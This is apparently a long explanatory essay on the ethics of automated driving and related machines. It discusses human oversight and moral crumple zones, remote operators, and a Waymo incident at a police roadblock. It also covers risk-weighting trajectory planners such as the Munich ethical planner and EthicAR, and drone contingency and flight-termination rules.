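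It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against "automation complacency" as contributing factors. Automation complacency means paying less attention to a machine because it usually works. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber used to put two people in each car but had removed the second, and it rarely checked the recordings of its operators. Thirty-five years earlier, Bainbridge's essay had described how hard it is to stay alert in a job like this.

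### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to people in such jobs. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and the company behind it. This can happen without designers intending it, simply because the operator is the person closest to the accident.

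After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The people who had chosen to suppress the braking, turn off Volvo's system and remove the second operator faced no charges.

Tempe doesn't fit Elish's idea perfectly, though, because the operator did have a good deal of control. She could have watched the road, and doing so would probably have saved Herzberg's life, so it was reasonable to hold her partly responsible. Elish's idea still helps to explain why only she was held criminally responsible, when the NTSB had found serious failings at the company too.

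A driver who gets a takeover request one second before a collision would be a clearer case, because they would be nominally in charge but have no real chance to act. A manufacturer might even want its software to switch off just before impact so that the records would show a human driving. The UN regulation guards against this by requiring the system to keep running throughout the takeover period.

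### Remote operators

A driverless taxi contacts remote staff when it needs help. They usually answer questions or suggest a path, for example by confirming that the taxi may cross a solid line to get around a broken-down van. Some companies also let remote staff steer a vehicle over a video link, which needs a much better connection.

Releasing a stopped car can be demanding. Kröger and Brettin expect the operator to check the car's route back into traffic, talk to the passengers if necessary, and sometimes switch off the automated system, take control and watch how the car performs afterwards. The operator needs technical knowledge, reliable data and enough time, and may also need some social skill, as the passengers could be frightened or angry.

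Part of the delay comes from the connection. If video takes a quarter of a second to reach the operator and a command takes as long to return, a car doing 50 km/h travels 7 metres before the command arrives, even if the operator reacts instantly. The operator also has to make sense of an unfamiliar scene, which takes much longer. By the time Cruise's remote staff connected after the San Francisco crash, the taxi was already dragging the woman. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters if the car is stationary and not in anybody's way.

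Companies publish little about staffing. In 2023 Cruise's chief executive said the company had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that cars were receiving help 2% to 4% of the time. On those figures, an assistant would be busy 30% to 80% of a shift. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

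Whether 70 people are enough depends on how many cars request help at once. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds, so 70 assistants can handle 140 a minute. If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, 50 arrive per minute and nobody waits long. But if 800 cars in one city each send one every two minutes, 400 arrive per minute and the queue grows by 260 every minute. These rates are invented, but something similar happened during San Francisco's power cut. A company that staffs its centre for an ordinary day will be short of people in an emergency, when other road users most need its cars out of the way.

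Kröger and Brettin think operators are likely to make mistakes, at least until they gain experience. An operator might have nothing to do for an hour and then have to deal with several cars at once, perhaps on a night shift and with incomplete data. Kröger and Brettin also see limits to handing a person a decision because the automated system couldn't cope with it. Remote staff could also end up in a moral crumple zone. An assistant who has ten seconds and a partial camera view to confirm that a junction is clear may get the blame for a collision with a cyclist who was outside the picture.

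### A police roadblock on the motorway

Police officers and road workers direct traffic whether or not a car has signaled for help, and a driver has to follow their instructions even if the road ahead looks clear.

On 6 November 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi reached a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where officers were using patrol cars to slow and hold back traffic while someone cleared debris from the road. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, reports that the taxi edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers moved their cars to block it, and it fell back in line without anyone being hurt. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, gives a more alarming account, in which the taxi "tried blasting past" two patrol cars and then tried to get around one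 that swerved in front of it.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety (2026) in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. A video of the traffic break had drawn millions of views, but the main reason for the order seems to have been a series of incidents at roadworks. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* gives the same explanation. The day before the traffic break, three Waymo taxis had driven into a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame.

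The problem had come up before. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) describes a recall that Waymo filed in June, covering 3,871 driving systems. The software could miss a work zone, or focus on another hazard, and drive through the zone at freeway speed. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars had entered lanes closed for construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo paused its freeway service, updated the software and resumed in the summer, but the department decided these corrections weren't enough.

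Waymo told reporters that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions. After the order, it also paused freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo's cars had been using freeways. According to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo must prove that its driverless cars can reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they can return to California's freeways.

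The taxi on Interstate 280 went ahead against instructions, whereas Waymo's taxis in the power cut had been too slow to proceed without permission. It isn't clear why the I-280 taxi headed for the gap, but a planner that classes patrol cars as ordinary slow vehicles would treat the gap as a chance to overtake. A car can defer to an officer only if its software can recognise and interpret the officer's instructions.

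The officers also had no quick way to direct the taxi. The California Highway Patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident. The officers had to drive into the taxi's path, risking a collision to protect whoever was clearing the debris. It would be safer if officers could send a message closing a stretch of road to every driverless car nearby.

Criminals could learn to send the same message, just as a robber in a yellow jacket could wave a taxi to a halt. Requiring more proof for riskier instructions would partly solve this. A car could slow down for almost anyone who seems to be directing traffic, but require confirmation before driving the wrong way up a road. Some passengers would still be vulnerable to robbers, so this rule too would protect some people at the expense of others.

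### When a person should decide

There are good reasons to involve a person. A person can notice things the designers never considered, explain a decision afterwards and answer for it. Police officers also have the legal authority to close a road, and car companies don't. And people may reasonably object to software deciding who bears a risk, even if it would decide well.

These reasons apply only if the person can affect the outcome. That takes enough time and information, the right skills, and real power to act, and some kinds of handover meet these conditions better than others.

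| Handover | Time | Information | Skill | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a driver, seconds before a crash | Too little | Poor if distracted | May have faded | Very little |
| To a driver, before a motorway exit | Enough | Usually good | Usually enough | Full |
| To remote staff, from a stopped car | Enough, unless there is a queue | Limited to the car's data | Depends on training | Only while the connection works |
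| To an officer directing traffic | Usually enough | Good | Trained | Only if the car obeys |

Philosophers and lawyers often discuss these conditions under the heading of "meaningful human control", a phrase that became popular in debates about autonomous weapons. Campaigners used it to argue that a person who just presses a button when a machine recommends an attack isn't really in control.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made the idea more precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) by proposing two conditions. The "tracking" condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The "tracing" condition requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility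 for it.

Neither condition requires anyone to have their hands on the wheel. An engineer who spends months deciding how a car should brake may have more meaningful control over a crash than a driver who looks up one second before it. This fits Nyholm and Smids' point that designers can't claim they lacked time to decide. Adding a human supervisor may even make control worse, if engineers then feel free to leave a dangerous gap for the supervisor to fill. Uber's software left such a gap for its operator during the second when it suppressed braking.

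Tracing is hard to apply in a large company, where hundreds of people may have shaped a single braking decision and none of them understands all of it. A company could partly address this by naming someone who must approve each important setting and has the power to refuse. Tracking doesn't settle moral disagreement, because a passenger in a hurry and a pedestrian crossing the road have different reasons, and the car can't give full weight to both.

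## Ethical choices in ordinary driving

The interests of passengers and pedestrians conflict even on trips where nothing goes wrong. Suppose the driverless taxi turns into a 500-metre street lined with parked cars, and a child might step out 12 metres ahead of it. As in the steel pipes example, the taxi takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Time to drive the street | If the child steps out |
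|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 60 seconds | The taxi stops 4.5 metres short |
| 40 km/h | 45 seconds | It hits the child at 5 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 36 seconds | It hits the child at 33 km/h |

Driving at 50 km/h rather than 30 saves the passenger 24 seconds, and the child bears most of the added risk. On nearly every trip there is no child, so the taxi could drive at 50 for years without hitting anyone. Himmelreich and Goodall prefer ordinary cases like this one to trolley problems. According to *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, from the IEAI, an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), even routine decisions about braking and distance implicitly determine which road user faces more risk.

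The planner chooses a speed using a cost function, which puts risk and delay on one scale. Suppose a child steps out at that distance once in a million trips, and an impact at 33 km/h causes a serious injury one time in five. Over a million trips, driving at 50 km/h instead of 30 would cause 0.2 serious injuries and save about 6,700 hours. The planner will choose 50 km/h over 30 only if its weights treat one serious injury as less bad than about 33,000 hours of delay. The engineers may never have made that comparison, and may simply have adjusted the weights until the ride felt right.

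### How sure a car must be before it brakes hard

Cameras and radar often pick up something that could be a person but could also be a shadow or a plastic bag. A car that brakes hard for every doubtful object will make many needless emergency stops and may be hit from behind, but if it waits until it is nearly certain, it will brake late for some real people.

Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *M* the harm from reacting late to a real hazard, and *F* the harm from a needless stop. On average, braking hard does less harm when:

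*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a late reaction does nine times as much harm as a needless stop, the car should brake hard whenever it is more than 10% sure that it needs to stop. The invented figures below compare three thresholds across a fleet over a year. In this example, a late reaction seriously injures someone ahead 9 times in 1,000, and a needless stop seriously injures someone behind once in 1,000.

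| Brakes hard when | Late reactions | Needless stops | Injured ahead | Injured behind | Total injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2% sure | 100 | 10,000 | 0.9 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| More than 10% sure | 600 | 1,000 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| More than 50% sure | 900 | 100 | 8.1 | 0.1 | 8.2 |

The 10% threshold leads to the fewest injuries, as the formula predicts. But a designer might think a pedestrian has a stronger claim to protection than someone in a following car. If an injury ahead counts as more than twice as bad as one behind, 2% is the best of the three thresholds, and if it counts as less than a third as bad, 50% is best.

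Uber's one-second suppression of hard braking worked much like a higher threshold. Better sensors would reduce both kinds of error, and lower speeds would make both less harmful. Engineers can therefore make this tradeoff less severe, but as long as the sensor data is sometimes ambiguous, the software needs a threshold.

### Small shifts across a fleet

A car driving between a lorry and a cyclist can move a little towards either. Suppose that moving 10 centimetres towards the cyclist raises the cyclist's risk of death from 10 to 12 in a billion passes and lowers the passenger's from 6 to 4. Neither could notice the difference. But if a fleet made a billion such passes a year, two more cyclists and two fewer passengers would die.

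*The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) calls this kind of choice a statistical trolley dilemma. A bull bar is a metal frame on the front of a car that protects the vehicle but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian. The three researchers and other members of the Moral Machine team later published an example in which conventional cars kill 100 people and either of two driving programs would cut the deaths to 20.

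| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |

A rule to save as many lives as possible doesn't favor either program. Program A prevents 81% of passenger deaths and 75% of cyclist deaths, while Program B prevents 99% and 5%. Both make each group safer than before, so a company selling Program B could truthfully say that its cars had made cycling safer. Program A seems fairer, since cyclists put other people at little risk and would gain almost nothing from the technology under B. A company whose customers are all passengers has a commercial reason to prefer B.

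A car chooses its position in the lane all the time, so the usual objection that crash dilemmas are rare doesn't apply to ordinary driving. Rahwan makes this reply in Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem*, adding that how aggressively a car overtakes also alters the risks to cyclists, passengers and pedestrians. Google has patented a method for moving a car within its lane to keep further from a large vehicle, even if that brings it closer to a smaller one on the other side, and for giving vulnerable road users more room. The patent shows that engineers had thought of both options, though not that any car drives this way.

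It would be hard to tell from crash records which program a company had chosen. A fleet with a fifth of the current American death rate would have to drive about 8.4 billion miles before 20 people had died, roughly 30 times as far as Waymo's driverless taxis had gone by June 2026. Anyone who wants to know sooner has to study near misses, passing distances or simulations. Even then, nobody could identify a particular cyclist who would have lived under the other program.

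### A planner that divides risk

The most detailed attempt to make driving software divide risk fairly comes from the Technical University of Munich (TUM). *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) describes a planner that generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each poses to every detected road user. The planner discards the paths that are too dangerous and picks the one that scores best among the rest, repeating the process ten times a second.

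The planner defines risk as:

risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens

To get the probability, the planner uses a neural network that predicts where each road user will be over the next few seconds. The network gives a spread of likely positions rather than a single point, and the planner calculates how much of that spread overlaps with the car's planned position.

Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how suddenly a collision would change a person's speed:

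change in A's speed = closing speed × B's mass ÷ (A's mass + B's mass)

If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist at a closing speed of 30 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. Curves fitted to American crash records then convert each change in speed into a probability of serious injury, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and people on foot or on bicycles. The harm score leaves out age, sex and property damage. Geisslinger and colleagues also declined to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. They still took a moral position, because their score measures only the chance of a serious injury and so treats the two alike.

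The planner then combines four terms:

risk cost = *w*₁ × total + *w*₂ × inequality + *w*₃ × worst-off − *w*₁ × responsibility

- Total risk is the average of everyone's risk, so that scenes with many people don't automatically score worse.
- Inequality is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- The worst-off term is the greatest harm that anyone might suffer on that path, however unlikely it is.
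- Responsibility is a discount on the risk of people who caused the danger, for example by riding through a red light. It can never cancel the whole of a person's risk, because the car would then be indifferent to hitting them.

The full cost function has separate terms for comfort and progress. A separate limit, the maximum acceptable risk, caps how much risk the planner may accept to improve them. If any paths stay under the limit, the planner must choose one of them. If none do, it ignores comfort and progress and considers only risk.

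*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024), a doctoral thesis on the same planner, describes a simulation in which a car comes up behind a slow scooter on a country road with lorries coming the other way. Without a limit on risk, the car overtakes. The further its speed falls below its target, the more risk it accepts to get past, because the planner's penalty for delay keeps growing. With a limit of one in ten million, it stays behind the scooter. Someone had to choose that limit, which made a specific rule about overtaking scooters unnecessary.

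### Two paths past a cyclist

The terms can conflict. In an invented example, a car can pass a cyclist on path A or path B. Path B leaves the cyclist more room but takes the car closer to oncoming traffic. One unit of risk is one in 10,000.

| | Cyclist | Passenger | Total | Highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Path B | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

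A planner that minimises total risk picks A, while planners that protect whoever faces the highest risk or that prefer equal shares of risk pick B.

Designers need weights to combine the principles. Geisslinger took them from a survey, with 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off. Using only the weights for total risk and equality, path A scores 0.53 × 2.0 + 0.12 × 2.0, or 1.30, and path B scores 0.53 × 2.25 + 0.12 × 0.5, or about 1.25. The planner chooses B because its score is lower, although equality has less than a quarter of the weight of total risk.

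The worst-off term could favour path A instead, because the Munich planner applies it to the severity of harm and ignores probability. Suppose the car goes faster on path B, so that a collision with the cyclist is less likely but more severe, with a harm of 0.8 rather than 0.6. The cyclist's risk is still lower on B, but the greatest possible harm is lower on A. A designer who said the car "protects the worst-off" could mean that it minimises either the greatest risk or the greatest possible harm.

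Responsibility can also change the planner's choice. If the cyclist has no lights and the planner therefore discounts their risk by half, the first two terms and the discount together come to 0.90 for path A and 0.99 for path B. The planner goes back to path A because it has the lower total, and the cyclist bears more of the danger. That may seem fair if the cyclist was careless, but the car can't tell why somebody broke a rule. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that a pedestrian who runs into the road to escape an attacker is different from one who does so carelessly, and that software may not have the information to distinguish them.

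The thesis uses other two-person cases to show why no single principle is enough. Equality alone would require inflicting the worst possible harm on both people for certain, rather than giving one of them a 10% chance of a slight injury. The worst-off principle alone would require two certain moderate injuries to avoid a 50% chance of two severe ones. Minimizing total risk alone can put all the risk on one person for a slightly lower total.

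### What happened in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenes for testing such software. They gave the principles equal weights and compared this ethical planner with a "selfish" planner, which minimised the risk to its own car, and a "standard" planner, which had no risk terms. Among the 100 highest risks under each planner, the ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, and exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. The benefit was less clear in the simulated collisions, where the harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attributed this mismatch to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

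For the thesis, Geisslinger reran the tests with weights for the three principles taken from a survey of 247 people. Each person answered nine questions, choosing between two ways of distributing probability and harm between two strangers. For 81% of participants, some combination of the three principles could reproduce every answer, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. The participants weren't a representative sample, and their weights varied greatly. Geisslinger used the average, but points out that it is a compromise and doesn't mean the participants agreed.

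The table shows harm scores summed over all the simulated collisions. The column for other vehicles is the thesis's figure for third parties minus its figures for pedestrians and cyclists.

| Planner | Own car | Other vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
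| Survey mixture | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk terms | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the survey mixture cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56%. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm to the automated car, but harm to that car rose by only 0.51. Harm to people in other vehicles, who hadn't chosen to ride in an automated car, rose by 1.07, about two thirds of the increase. The totals are so small, though, that a few collisions could account for the difference.

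Minimising total risk did almost as well for pedestrians and cyclists as the mixture, and slightly better overall, so these results don't give much support to using the more complicated mixture. The worst-off principle did badly even for the people it seems designed to protect. Because it ignores probability, it can steer a car away from a remote chance of a severe collision and towards a likely collision that is only slightly less severe.

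The limit on acceptable risk had a larger effect on total harm than the choice between the ethical and selfish planners. With a limit of one in 100,000, total harm for the survey mixture fell from 15.21 to 12.00, a drop about ten times the gap between the mixture and the selfish planner. A stricter limit of one in a million raised it to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this increase to the other vehicles in CommonRoad, which follow a fixed script and don't react, so they may drive into a car that slows down. For the same reason, neither the article nor the thesis could meaningfully test the responsibility term.

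Many of the scenarios were also deliberately hard. In a 2023 competition on the same platform, the winning planners solved only 36% of the problems in one phase and 50% in the other. The results therefore provide little evidence of how much harm a planner would cause on ordinary streets. When the article came out, TUM (2023) said that the software had been tested only in simulation and that road tests would follow.

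Geisslinger found that the selfish and ethical planners usually chose paths that looked almost the same, even though the harm they caused differed over 2,000 scenarios. Program A and Program B might look just as similar to someone watching a single car go by.

### Risk as other people see it

The Munich planner calculates every risk from what its own car can sense and predict. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that the same manoeuvre can carry a different risk from another road user's point of view. An automated car that overtakes through a driver's blind spot may measure exactly how much room it has, but the driver doesn't know it is there and could react badly when it cuts in.

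Tolksdorf and colleagues say that the Munich planner ignores differences in what people can see and in how badly a collision would hurt them. They are right about what people can see, but they overstate the criticism about harm, because the planner's harm formula gives a cyclist and a driver very different scores for the same collision.

Their own planner can minimise the risk from the car's point of view, the risk from other people's, or the average of the two. They tested it in 683 CommonRoad scenarios involving junctions, merging and motorway driving. They ran each scenario seven times, varying how uncertain the other road users were about what the car would do next.

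At one T-junction, the car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle when it counted only its own risk, but waited when it used the average. Counting other people's risk didn't always make the car more cautious. In a merging scenario where it used the average throughout, it accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its movements, but slowed down and took a wider gap when they couldn't.

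Across the tests, using the average instead of the car's own view reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. Considering only other people's risk gave the worst overall result, because the car took on so much risk.

The researchers had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because almost no software exists to estimate how predictable a car looks from outside. The other vehicles also didn't react to the car, a serious limitation in a study of how people respond to surprises. Averaging the two points of view is also a choice of weights, because it counts a unit of risk as equally bad from either side.

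### Learning to drive within a risk limit

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, let a training process settle how much risk should count. Their system, EthicAR, learns by trial and error in scenes recorded from real traffic, with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. It earns a reward for driving safely and efficiently, but must keep its accumulated "ethical risk" below a limit, η. They calculate this risk from collision probability and harm, as the Munich planner does. During training, the software maximises:

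driving reward − *λ* × (accumulated risk − *η*)

When the system exceeds the limit, training raises *λ*, which increases the penalty for risk. When the system stays well below the limit, training lowers *λ*. The designers choose the limit, and training finds the rate at which the system gives up progress to reduce risk. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the software replays them more often during training. The trained network picks a target speed, a position in the lane and the time to get there, and conventional software steers and brakes.

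Li and Okhrin report that EthicAR reduced ethical risk compared with other methods while still driving well. But the system used the paths that pedestrians and cyclists had actually taken in the recordings, with some random error added, whereas a real car would have to predict them. The results may therefore overstate how well EthicAR would protect the people the researchers most wanted to protect.

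### A cyclist and a double yellow line

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts, twelve from universities and six from industry, to consider an everyday case. An automated car is taking someone to an important meeting when it comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty for now, and there is no safe passing zone in sight.

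The experts' reasons for choosing one manoeuvre over another fell into 13 categories. They consistently put safety first, but were more flexible about traffic rules and weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance against each other. Suryana and colleagues conclude that a car should be able to deviate from traffic law, within limits, when following it strictly would undermine something more important.

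Putting safety first doesn't settle what the car should do, because each option is safer for different people. Squeezing past inside the lane endangers the cyclist. Crossing the line gives the cyclist room but endangers the passenger and anyone who appears in the opposite lane. Waiting behind is safest for a while, though the cyclist may feel pressured and a driver further back may try something more dangerous. The interviews help identify considerations that a cost function might leave out, but they can't determine how much each one should count. The researchers also found their experts through professional contacts and referrals, so other experts might disagree.

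Suryana and colleagues point out that automated vehicles have to encode such tradeoffs systematically. If the software lets a car cross into an empty lane to pass a slow cyclist, every car in the fleet will do the same in that situation.

### Do the numbers claim too much?

A weight of 0.53 looks far more exact than the opinions and estimates behind it. The Munich planner's risk figures account for errors in predicting other people's movements but not for errors in detecting them or in locating the car. The planner can also predict positions beyond the edge of the road, which makes it underestimate the chance of a collision on the road. In the two-path example, path A has the lower total risk only if the cyclist's risk there is below 3.5 units. If the true risk were 17% higher than the estimate of 3.0, A would be the wrong choice, and nobody can measure such small risks that accurately.

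Setting a precise risk limit doesn't guarantee the intended result either. When Geisslinger added the limit to a planner with no risk terms, tightening the limit from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 slightly raised the average risk.

The principles may also not belong in one sum. *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the Munich planner. Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise the objection as saying that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these can directly oppose one another. The worst-off principle is a plausible example of one taken out of context. John Rawls proposed it for the basic institutions of a society, which shape people's whole lives, and it isn't obvious that it applies to a choice about half a metre of road.

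Defenders of explicit weights can reply that a planner without them still makes tradeoffs. Under the planner with no risk terms, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about five times as much harm as under the survey mixture. In the street with parked cars, driving a taxi at 50 km/h trades a higher risk of injuring a child for less delay, whether or not anyone has calculated how many hours are saved per injury. Calculating that figure can help prevent injuries. If the company accepts 500,000 hours of delay per injury prevented on other streets, it could slow the taxi down beside the parked cars, speed it up a little elsewhere, and prevent more injuries with the same total delay.

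This reply is right that a choice must be made, but it doesn't justify any particular number. Designers could test whether a choice stays the same across the plausible range of risks and weights. If it changes, a plain rule might work better, such as leaving at least 1.5 metres when passing a bicycle. That rule also implies weights, but a cyclist can see whether a car is obeying it, and people can debate a distance of 1.5 metres more easily than a figure like 0.53.

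### Designer or machine?

In a planner with fixed weights, designers make the moral choice in advance. They decide which harms count, how much each principle matters and how much risk the car may take. The software then applies those decisions to a particular cyclist on a particular road. Similarly, when donor organs are matched to patients, a committee decides how much urgency and waiting time should count, and a program ranks the patients. The committee can't foresee every ranking, but it would be odd to say that the program had made the moral judgement.

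Tolksdorf and colleagues observe that balancing safety, efficiency and ethics now falls mainly to the designer. Geisslinger and colleagues would rather have the weights come from a social consensus, though they also want to let them vary between countries and even individual users. If passengers chose the weights, they could lower their own risk by raising a stranger's.

In a learned system, engineers may not choose the tradeoff directly. Li and Okhrin chose the risk limit for EthicAR, but no person chose *λ*, the rate at which it exchanges progress for safety. Even if a network has no weights that anyone can read, engineers can measure how it behaves, for example by simulating thousands of passes and recording how much room it leaves a cyclist when there is a lorry on the other side. If they do this before release and accept the result, they have still chosen the tradeoff. If they release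 the cars without checking, they are responsible for letting the training process set it.

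## Drones, ships, care robots and walking robots

A car in trouble can usually stop within seconds, and a stopped car stays where it is without using power. The idea of a minimal risk condition relies on this. Stopping is harder or riskier for other narrow autonomous machines. A hovering drone has to keep its motors running to stay up, a large ship takes many minutes to stop and then drifts, and a two-legged robot can fall over if someone cuts its power. A care robot can safely stand still, but the patient beside it may be getting worse.

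### Drones that can't stop

European drone operators plan two stages of response to trouble in flight. EASA (2023), the EU's aviation safety agency, describes them in slides on SORA, a method for assessing the risk of a drone flight. In an abnormal situation, the operator uses contingency procedures: the drone returns home, a person flies it manually, or it lands at a site chosen in advance. In an emergency, the drone lands as soon as possible or the operator activates a flight termination system, which deliberately ends the flight, often by cutting the motors. An older version of SORA, published by the Swedish transport agency Transportstyrelsen, counts an operation as out of control if, among other things, its outcome "highly relies on providence".

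In a typical return-to-home design, a drone that loses its radio link climbs to a preset height, flies back to where it took off and lands. Like braking in the lane, this is a fixed default that doesn't weigh one person's safety against another's. It only works if the drone can determine its position, has enough charge and has a clear place to land. With five minutes of battery left and a speed of 10 metres per second, the drone can get home from 3 km away at most. Hovering uses roughly as much power as flying, so waiting two minutes for a remote operator's advice would reduce its range by about 1.2 km, whereas Waymo's taxis at the dark junctions could wait much longer.

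Flight termination involves a more obvious tradeoff, because it endangers people under the drone to protect people and aircraft further along its path. iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series*, a catalogue entry for a draft European standard, lists parachutes and energy-absorbing structures as ways to soften the impact. But a parachute also makes it harder to predict who will be underneath, because the drone falls more slowly and drifts further in the wind. A drone that loses all lift at 120 metres hits the ground after about five seconds, ignoring air resistance. Under a parachute that lowers it at 5 metres per second, it takes 24 seconds, and a wind of 8 metres per second carries it about 190 metres sideways.

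European operators have to consider those people before take-off. Under EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), the ground risk class of a flight, from 1 to 10, depends on the drone's size, its maximum speed and the population density of the area below, which includes a buffer around the planned flight. This requirement, already in force, resembles Brettin and colleagues' proposal to allow remotely driven cars only where they could stop safely. In the US, final rules for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight were still under federal review on 3 December 2026, as Ryan reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

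Regulators also have to assume a failure rate for termination. According to DroneXL's *DCRO* (2025), the newest version of SORA uses a rate of one departure from planned airspace per 1,000 flight hours and a one-in-ten chance that termination fails, which gives one flyaway in 10,000 hours. The industry critics behind DCRO think these figures are too pessimistic and make the containment rules too strict. If they are right, the rules prevent useful flights for little benefit, but if they are wrong, relaxing the rules would shift risk to people who live near flight paths and gain nothing from the flights.

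### Weighing the people below

*Multi-Aircraft Scheduling Optimization in Urban Environments* (2024) uses a simple formula for the danger to people on the ground:

risk = chance that the aircraft fails × people in the crash zone × chance that each of them dies

The crash zone is a circle as wide as the aircraft is long. The chance of death depends on the energy of the impact and on how well trees and buildings shelter people.

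Suppose a one-metre drone fails once in 10,000 flight hours and kills half the people it hits. Over a district with 5,000 people per square kilometre, all of them outdoors, it would cause about 2 deaths in 10 million flight hours. Over a festival crowd with two people per square metre, the risk would be 400 times higher. Flying over the crowd for ten seconds would therefore be as dangerous as flying over the district for more than an hour.

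The result depends heavily on where people are at the time. *Risk Analysis of Unmanned Aerial System Operations in Urban Airspace* (Oh, Yoon and Kim, 2022) compared risk maps of part of Seoul based on where people live with maps based on where they actually are. On the maps based on actual location, the no-fly areas clustered around offices and shops during the day. A planner that used only the census could send drones over busy shopping streets at noon to avoid flats whose residents are out.

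Once an aircraft is in trouble, software may have to choose where it comes down. Tekaslan and Atkins (2026), in *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, simulated engine failures in a Cessna 182, a small propeller plane, near Washington, D.C. Their planner first chooses a runway by adding up weighted scores:

| Consideration | Weight |
|---|---|
| How easily the plane can glide there | 0.50 |
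| Not a commercial airport | 0.15 |
| Not a military airfield | 0.15 |
| Headwind for landing | 0.10 |
| Length and width of the runway | 0.05 |

People on the ground aren't in the table and count only in the next step, when the planner searches for a path to the runway and adds a penalty for flying over densely populated areas. It also adds a penalty for every second spent in or near busy air routes and no-fly zones, and this accumulates along the whole path. Twenty seconds at an airspace risk of 0.5, for example, adds 10. The population penalty covers only the latest stretch and can't exceed 1 before weighting. As Tekaslan and Atkins point out, population therefore affects the search only when the airspace risk is negligible.

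So in practice, the planner prioritises avoiding other aircraft over avoiding people on the ground. This order is defensible, because a collision with an airliner could kill far more people than a gliding Cessna would. But it results from the size of the numbers, so an engineer who read only the list of cost terms might think the planner was balancing the two risks. The planner took 2.9 seconds on average when it considered only airspace risk. In one proposed mode it would choose the path itself, and in another it would offer two paths to the pilots or to operators on the ground. A drone falling from 120 metres, unlike a gliding plane, wouldn't leave them time to choose.

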